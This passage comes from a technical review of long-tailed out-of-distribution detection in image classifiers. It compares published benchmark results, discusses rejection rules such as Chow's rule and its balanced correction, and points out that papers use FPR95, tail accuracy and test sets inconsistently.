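Zhang and colleagues (2025) brought the idea to long-tailed detection in DARL. In the comparison by Peng and colleagues, DARL has the highest accuracy of all eleven models on both CIFAR sets, at 87.71% and 56.63%. Its detection performance depends on the score. On CIFAR100-LT, it has the lowest AUROC of the eleven with energy but the third highest with HPM. DARL therefore shows a steep trade-off between accuracy and detection with energy, but most of it disappears with HPM, which uses the features.

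Peng and colleagues list DARL only among the models trained without outliers, so their figures do not show how well DARL resolves a conflict between classification and an outlier loss. A conflict during training also does not prove that the trained network must do worse at one goal to do better at the other, because the gradients describe small steps from the current weights, and other weights may do better at both.

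### Rejection when every class counts equally

A false rejection does less harm if the classifier would have mislabelled the image anyway. On ImageNet-LT, PASCL and EAT both accept about 12.4% of known images at the threshold that catches 95% of outliers. PASCL labels 89.55% of the accepted images correctly and EAT only 77.80%, even though EAT is more accurate over all images. EAT therefore rejects more images that it would have labelled correctly.

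Wei and colleagues attribute such cases to EAT keeping more known images, but here both methods keep about the same number. A likelier explanation is that the two methods score images differently. PASCL uses the largest class probability, which is also low for a known image that could belong to either of two classes. EAT uses the outlier-class probability, which can be low for such an image, so EAT accepts it and may then mislabel it. EnergyOE has a similarly low figure of 74.38%, and the energy score it uses ignores how the logits divide between classes.

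Research on learning to reject addresses the choice of which images to leave unlabelled. The standard rule, published by Chow in 1970, minimises the error rate plus a cost $c$ for each rejected image. If $p_y(x)$ is the true probability of class $y$ given the image, the best decision is to reject when

$$\max_y\, p_y(x) < 1-c$$

and otherwise to choose the most probable class. The MSP score with a fixed threshold follows the same rule, using the network's estimates.

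Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Reject Meets Long-Tail Learning*, show that Chow's rule is wrong when rare classes should count as much as common ones. They divide the classes into $M$ groups, which could be head and tail or one group per class, and minimise

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{g=1}^{M} P\big(\text{wrong label}\mid \text{accepted},\, g\big) + c\,P(\text{rejected}).$$

If a system accepts 8,000 head images and 400 tail images, one mislabelled tail image adds 20 times as much to the balanced error as one mislabelled head image. This ratio depends on which images the system rejects, so no class weights fixed in advance can be correct.

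The corrected classifier chooses the class with the largest $p_y(x)/\alpha_{g(y)}$, where $g(y)$ is the group of class $y$. It rejects the image when

$$\max_y \frac{p_y(x)}{\alpha_{g(y)}} < \sum_{y}\Big(\frac{1}{\alpha_{g(y)}}-\mu_{g(y)}\Big)p_y(x) - c, \qquad \alpha_g = M\,P(\text{accepted},\, g).$$

The sum of $p_y(x)/\alpha_{g(y)}$ minus its largest term is the expected loss from a wrong label. The term $\mu_g$ favors accepting an image from group $g$, because each accepted image increases the denominator of the group's error rate. Differentiating the objective gives $\mu_g = e_g/\alpha_g$, where $e_g$ is the error rate among the group's accepted images. With $\alpha_g = 1$ and $\mu_g = 0$, the formula reduces to Chow's rule.

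An invented example shows the difference. In it, $c$ is 0.1, 4.8% of images are trucks, and the rest are airplanes. The system accepts trucks amounting to 4% of all images, with a 20% error rate, and airplanes amounting to 80% of all images, with a 10% error rate.

| Rule | Rejects an image when its probability of being a truck is |
|---|---|
| Chow's rule | between 10% and 90% |
| Chow's rule after class-balanced training | between 0.6% and 31% |
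| Corrected rule | between 1.6% and 15% |

The rules do not reject equal numbers of images in this comparison, but the positions of the ranges matter. A 60% probability of "truck" is strong evidence for a rare class, so the corrected rule accepts the image as a truck, while Chow's rule rejects it. With two classes, the corrected rule is equivalent to one fixed threshold per class, but with more classes the threshold varies by image because it depends on all the class probabilities.

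Class-balanced training, including logit adjustment in the loss, does not fully fix Chow's rule, because it replaces $\alpha_g$ with each group's fixed share of the training data and multiplies by $1-c$ instead of subtracting $c$.

To apply the corrected rule, Narasimhan and colleagues use the probabilities estimated by an ordinary trained network. For each candidate set of $\mu_g$, they start with a guess for $\alpha_g$, apply the rule to held-out images, count the accepted images in each group and update $\alpha_g$. After several rounds, they keep the candidate with the lowest balanced error. With only a head and a tail group, the search has one free parameter.

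The tests used long-tailed versions of CIFAR-100, ImageNet and iNaturalist. Tail classes are those with at most 20 training images. The table gives the area under the curve of balanced error against the share of images rejected, averaged over five trials. Lower values are better.

| Method | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chow's rule | 0.509 | 0.409 | 0.131 |
| Chow's rule after class-balanced training | 0.359 | 0.213 | 0.111 |
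| Chow's rule after worst-group training | 0.325 | 0.197 | 0.110 |
| Corrected rule | 0.292 | 0.205 | 0.108 |

The corrected rule beats Chow's rule by a wide margin on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet without retraining the network. Training with group weights also achieves most of that gain, and worst-group training, which minimises the error of whichever group currently does worst, is slightly better on ImageNet. Chow's rule remains best on ordinary error, where common classes count for more, so the choice of rule depends on which classes' errors matter.

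The balanced objective averages errors only over accepted images and adds the same penalty $c$ for every rejection, so rejecting all the difficult truck images adds little to the objective when trucks are rare. A clinic that must identify Merkel-cell carcinoma would therefore also need to limit how many carcinoma images the system rejects.

The rule also assumes that every image belongs to a known class. An outlier that resembles an airplane can have a high airplane probability and pass any threshold based on class probabilities alone. Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues (2024), in *Plugin Estimators for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Detection*, consider rejecting both outliers and uncertain images from known classes, and note that earlier research had studied the two problems separately.

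## What the published comparisons establish

Papers on long-tailed detection usually compare a new method's results with figures copied from earlier papers. These comparisons are valid only if the papers use the same measure, test images and class groups. On the CIFAR benchmarks, AUROC and overall accuracy can mostly be compared across papers, but FPR95 and tail accuracy cannot. On ImageNet-LT, even AUROC comparisons are doubtful.

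### Two FPR95 figures for the same detector

Wang and colleagues report an FPR95 of 34.80% for outlier exposure on CIFAR10-LT, and Miao and colleagues report 53.19%. Wang's figure is a false rejection rate, while Miao's is a false acceptance rate. The AUROCs are almost equal, at 89.92% and 89.76%, so the detectors are about equally good.

PASCL is a clearer example. Both papers report an AUROC of 90.99% and an accuracy of 77.08% for it, so they almost certainly describe the same models, but one reports an FPR95 of 33.36% and the other 42.90%.

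Calculating one rate from the other requires the individual scores. If the scores of known images and outliers were normally distributed with equal spread, an AUROC of 89.8% would mean that both rates were about 44%. For outlier exposure, one rate is higher than that and the other is lower, probably because the scores of known images are more spread out, with many tail images scoring close to the outliers.

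How large an improvement looks also depends on the measure. The false acceptance rate depends on the 5% of known images that look least familiar, many of which belong to tail classes. The false rejection rate depends on the 5% of outliers that look most familiar. Liu and colleagues found that most of these outliers receive head-class labels. PASCL, which works on tail images, lowers the false acceptance rate on CIFAR10-LT by 10.3 points but the false rejection rate by only 1.3.

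### A table that combines both measures

Udayangani and colleagues define FPR95 as the false acceptance rate, but their main comparison on the CIFAR sets includes figures of both kinds.

| Method | CIFAR10-LT | CIFAR100-LT | Same figures in | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 34.65 | 68.89 | Wang and colleagues | false rejection |
| PASCL | 33.36 | 67.44 | Wang and colleagues | false rejection |
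| Open-sampling | 36.92 | 78.18 | Miao and colleagues | false acceptance |
| COCL | 30.88 | 74.09 | Miao and colleagues | false acceptance |

In the combined table, COCL looks 5 points worse than outlier exposure on CIFAR100-LT, but it was 12 points better when Miao and colleagues measured both methods the same way. Open-sampling also looks worse than outlier exposure in the combined table but is better in theirs.

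The mixture leaves some doubt about which rate the graph method's own FPR95 figures are (10.60% on CIFAR10-LT and 50.34% on CIFAR100-LT). The paper defines FPR95 as a false acceptance rate, but code adapted from earlier work could have computed the other rate. Checking the released code would settle the question.

The graph method leads on the CIFAR sets whether its reported rates are false rejection rates or false acceptance rates. Among the methods without pre-training in that comparison, the lowest false rejection rates are 28.83% and 61.15%, and the lowest false acceptance rates are 30.88% and 74.09%. The graph method's rates are well below all four. Udayangani and colleagues claim margins of 12.55 and 8.51 points over a fine-tuned pre-trained network. They ran that network themselves, so they probably used the same measure for it and the graph method.

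Peng and colleagues define FPR95 as the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, but they don't say whether the positives are known images or outliers. Readers therefore can't tell with confidence which of the two measures they used.

### AUROC and like-for-like rates

The table below separates the two rates. A dash means the comparisons used here don't include that rate for the full method. "EnergyOE" is the fine-tuned version, and "balanced energy" is Choi and colleagues' method, which penalises outliers more when they resemble common classes.

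| Method | CIFAR10-LT: AUROC | False rejection | False acceptance | CIFAR100-LT: AUROC | False rejection | False acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 89.77 | 34.65 | 53.19 | 72.91 | 68.89 | 86.30 |
| PASCL | 90.99 | 33.36 | 42.90 | 73.32 | 67.44 | 79.38 |
| EnergyOE | 91.92 | 33.79 | 33.80 (?) | 76.40 | 64.54 | 76.33 |
| Open-sampling | 91.94 | – | 36.92 | 74.37 | – | 78.18 |
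| Balanced energy | 92.56 | 30.60 | 32.83 | 77.75 | 61.15 | 74.86 |
| EAT | 92.87 | 28.83 | – | 75.45 | 64.01 | – |
| COCL | 93.28 | – | 30.88 | 78.25 | – | 74.09 |

The question mark is there because EnergyOE's two rates on CIFAR10-LT differ by only 0.01 points, so Miao and colleagues may have copied the false rejection rate without converting it. The near match could also be a coincidence, since balanced energy's two rates on the same dataset are only 2.2 points apart. On CIFAR100-LT, EnergyOE's two rates differ by 12 points, so they clearly converted the rate there.

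No rate is published for both EAT and COCL, so they can be ranked only by AUROC. COCL's AUROC is 0.4 points higher on CIFAR10-LT and 2.8 points higher on CIFAR100-LT.

EnergyOE has no component designed for long-tailed data, yet its AUROC is higher than PASCL's on both datasets and higher than EAT's on CIFAR100-LT. Part of this advantage comes from fine-tuning, because the version Wang and colleagues trained from scratch had a lower AUROC than PASCL on both datasets.

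### Different definitions of the tail

Tail accuracy has a similar problem because papers define the tail differently. Udayangani and colleagues count the rarest half of the classes. Miao and colleagues use the rarest 40% in their training losses but don't state whether their tail accuracies cover the same classes. *Refined Separate Class Learning* uses the rarest 60% by default. In CIFAR10-LT, the tail has 504 training images if it covers 40% of the classes, 891 at 50% and 1,536 at 60%. Jiang and colleagues count only classes with fewer than 20 training images, so CIFAR10-LT has no tail classes under their definition.

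For outlier exposure on CIFAR10-LT, Miao and colleagues report a tail accuracy of 55.91% and Udayangani and colleagues report 62.80%, although their overall accuracies are nearly the same, at 73.59% and 73.86%. A difference in which classes they count as tail probably doesn't explain the gap. If the lower figure covered only the four rarest classes and the higher one also included dogs, a single model with both tail accuracies would have to label 90% of dogs correctly, but its average over the five head classes is only 84.92%.

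If both figures cover half of the classes, the model used by Miao and colleagues must have a head accuracy of 91.3%, more than 6 points above the other model's. The figures do not fit a single model under either reading, so the papers probably used different models, whether or not their definitions also differ.

This uncertainty also affects later tables. Udayangani and colleagues list the tail accuracies that Miao and colleagues published for COCL, along with head accuracies that exactly match those calculated by assuming the head and tail each contain half the classes. The head accuracy listed for COCL on ImageNet-LT is 74.17%. If the tail figure covers 40% of the classes, 74.17% is not the accuracy of any group of classes, and the other 60% average 66.5%.

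Even allowing for this problem, the graph method has higher tail accuracy than COCL on CIFAR10-LT (88.76% compared with 77.90%). If COCL's figure leaves out the dog class, adding it at the average accuracy of the other non-tail classes would raise the figure to only about 79%.

### Different test images for ImageNet-LT

AUROC has the same meaning in every paper, but the papers don't all seem to use the same known images for ImageNet-LT. The evidence is the area under the precision-recall curve, which for a detector that scores at random equals the share of positives in the test set. Wang and colleagues tested 50,000 known images and 50,000 outliers, and their nearly random MSP baseline had an area of 51.63%, close to the expected 50%.

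In the comparison by Miao and colleagues, the MSP baseline is also not far above chance, with an AUROC of 55.78%. Its area under the precision-recall curve is 35.60% with known images as the positives and 74.18% with outliers as the positives, so outliers probably outnumbered known images by more than two to one. This is consistent with a set of 20,000 known images, the size described in *Refined Separate Class Learning*, which would put chance at 28.6% and 71.4%.

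The proportion of outliers does not affect AUROC, but a different selection of known images can. Several methods change places between the two comparisons.

| Method | AUROC in Miao and colleagues | AUROC in Udayangani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 68.33 | 66.33 |
| PASCL | 68.00 | 68.00 |
| EnergyOE | 69.43 | 65.33 |
| Open-sampling | 69.23 | 68.01 |
| Balanced energy | 71.16 | 66.89 |
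| COCL | 71.85 | 69.93 |

Balanced energy beats PASCL by 3.2 points in one comparison and trails it by 1.1 in the other. PASCL beats outlier exposure only in the comparison by Udayangani and colleagues, whose figures for both methods match those of Wang and colleagues. Miao and colleagues list the same AUROC for PASCL but a higher one for outlier exposure, so they may have compared a copied figure with a new one. COCL has the highest AUROC in both comparisons, but it leads EAT by only 0.1 points in the one by Udayangani and colleagues.

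The graph method has an AUROC of 74.76% on ImageNet-LT, and the method in *Refined Separate Class Learning* has 78.90% without pre-training. The test sets probably differ, so the two papers don't establish which method is better.

The uncertainty about FPR95 also matters more on this benchmark. The graph method's 82.42% is worse than COCL's published 75.60% if it is a false acceptance rate, and worse than PATT's 80.57% if it is a false rejection rate.

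### Training with and without auxiliary outliers

Auxiliary outliers make a large difference for an ordinary classifier trained from scratch. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, replacing the MSP baseline with outlier exposure raised AUROC by 17.6 points on CIFAR10-LT and 12.5 on ImageNet-LT. To test whether specialised methods also need the outliers, Peng and colleagues compared four methods trained with and without them. The table gives the highest AUROC each model reached with any of their six scores.

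| Method | CIFAR10-LT: with → without | CIFAR100-LT: with → without |
|---|---|---|
| PATT | 86.25 → 90.17 | 81.41 → 82.61 |
| AdaptOD | 77.75 → 79.36 | 67.22 → 72.82 |
| COCL | 89.75 → 76.38 | 73.46 → 76.86 |
| EAT | 79.57 → 68.16 | 68.04 → 70.09 |

On CIFAR10-LT, PATT and AdaptOD improve when trained without auxiliary outlier images, while COCL and EAT get much worse. COCL and EAT have extra outputs for outliers, and without those images, these outputs have no training examples.

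Removing outliers improves all four methods on CIFAR100-LT, but for COCL and EAT the improvement depends on the score used. With the energy score, it lowers COCL's AUROC by 3.4 points and EAT's by 4.4. The improvements in the table come from HPM, the distance score that Peng and colleagues proposed. Choosing the best of six scores after seeing the test results also makes every figure look somewhat better than it should.

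Training with outliers helps on ImageNet-100-LT, where the test outliers resemble the known classes. With HPM, removing the training outliers lowers AUROC by 1.0 points for PATT, 3.8 for COCL and 5.3 for EAT.

These results are informative only if the models represent the original methods well. Comparing the models' accuracies with the published ones is a partial check. Each cell gives accuracy on CIFAR10-LT, then CIFAR100-LT.

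| Method | Published, with outliers | Peng and colleagues, with | Peng and colleagues, without |
|---|---|---|---|
| PATT | 84.77 / 50.07 | 79.86 / 48.22 | 83.01 / 51.33 |
| COCL | 81.56 / 46.41 | 80.08 / 45.10 | 76.81 / 45.99 |
| EAT | 81.31 / 46.23 | 79.50 / 43.70 | 73.40 / 41.39 |
| PASCL | 77.08 / 43.10 | – | 85.78 / 50.88 |

COCL comes within 1.5 points of its published accuracy on both datasets, and EAT within 2.5. PATT trained with outliers falls 4.9 points short on CIFAR10-LT. PATT may therefore appear to improve without outliers only because the version with outliers was weak.

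The gap is larger for AdaptOD, whose model with outliers classifies 57.57% of CIFAR10-LT images correctly, compared with the 72.34% that Wang and colleagues obtained with a plain classifier. The different test outliers and scores that Peng and colleagues used can't explain this gap, because neither affects how many known images the classifier labels correctly. The AdaptOD comparison is therefore poor evidence about the effect of outliers.

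PASCL has the opposite discrepancy, with accuracy 8 to 9 points above the published figure when it is trained without outliers. Removing the outliers might account for some of the gain, but a better training recipe probably accounts for more, because the plain classifier that Peng and colleagues trained is also more accurate than the published PASCL. Older comparisons may therefore exaggerate the need for outliers because their baseline classifier was weak.

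A good detector on the CIFAR sets does not require auxiliary outliers. PATT reaches 90.17% on CIFAR10-LT without them, using an ordinary energy score. It is unclear whether outliers would still improve a well-trained model. One could test this directly by training the same strong classifier with and without outlier exposure, keeping everything else fixed, and evaluating on the SC-OOD test sets.

### The withdrawal of 80 Million Tiny Images

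The auxiliary outliers for the CIFAR benchmarks usually come from 80 Million Tiny Images, which Torralba, Fergus and Freeman published in 2008. They withdrew it in 2020 because it contained derogatory category names and offensive images, and asked researchers to stop using it and delete their copies. Wang et al., Miao et al., Liu et al. and Udayangani et al. all trained on images from it in work published after the withdrawal.

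Exactly replicating most of the CIFAR results above therefore requires images that their creators asked people to delete. Miao and colleagues trained on a subset of 300,000 images, so someone repeating their experiment would need that subset as well as their code.

Replacing the auxiliary outliers with images from another collection could change the results. The outliers and both CIFAR sets come from 80 Million Tiny Images, so the images are the same size and have similar origins. With outliers from elsewhere, the network might learn to recognise differences in image processing instead of unfamiliar objects. Shrunken ImageNet photographs would also overlap with the Tiny ImageNet test outliers unless researchers removed the shared classes first.

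A new method trained on substitute outliers also can't be compared fairly with the older methods' published figures. Those methods would need retraining on the same substitute, starting with outlier exposure, EnergyOE and COCL. ImageNet-LT does not have this problem, because its auxiliary outliers come from ImageNet-22k.

### Rankings that hold up, and outliers that remain hard

On CIFAR10-LT, the published results are reliable enough to rank PASCL above outlier exposure, and the later methods above PASCL. PASCL's lead over outlier exposure in AUROC is more than four times the standard deviation of either method. Balanced energy, EAT and COCL beat PASCL by another 1.6 to 2.3 points, and the available error rates are consistent with this. The order among those three is less certain because they are within 0.7 points of one another.

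On CIFAR100-LT, COCL and balanced energy have the highest AUROC in the like-for-like table and are half a point apart. PASCL leads outlier exposure by 0.4 points, which is less than outlier exposure's standard deviation of 0.68 points, so the AUROC difference is not enough to show that PASCL is better there. The graph method has the highest AUROC on both CIFAR sets, but it benefits from pre-training and large test batches.

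These rankings are averages over six outlier sets and provide little information about outliers that resemble the known classes. The table gives AUROC for three combinations of known images and outliers.

| Method | CIFAR10-LT, CIFAR-100 outliers | CIFAR100-LT, CIFAR-10 outliers | CIFAR100-LT, house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 83.40 | 62.23 | 77.61 |
| PASCL | 84.43 | 62.33 | 80.19 |
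| Balanced energy | 85.20 | 59.40 | 88.66 |
| EAT | 85.93 | 61.62 | 83.11 |
| COCL | 86.63 | 62.05 | 89.20 |
| Graph method, pre-trained | 92.08 | 75.08 | 97.02 |

On CIFAR100-LT, balanced energy and COCL improve on outlier exposure by 11 to 12 points when the outliers are house numbers. When the outliers are CIFAR-10 objects, no method in the table gains more than 0.1 points without pre-training. Pre-training helps much more, but even the graph method's AUROC is 22 points lower on CIFAR-10 objects than on house numbers.

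ImageNet-LT is similarly difficult. PASCL wrongly flags 87.53% of known images as outliers when it catches 95% of actual outliers. Lowering the required detection rate to 80% doesn't help much, since PASCL still flags 62.48% of known images and outlier exposure flags 65.28%.
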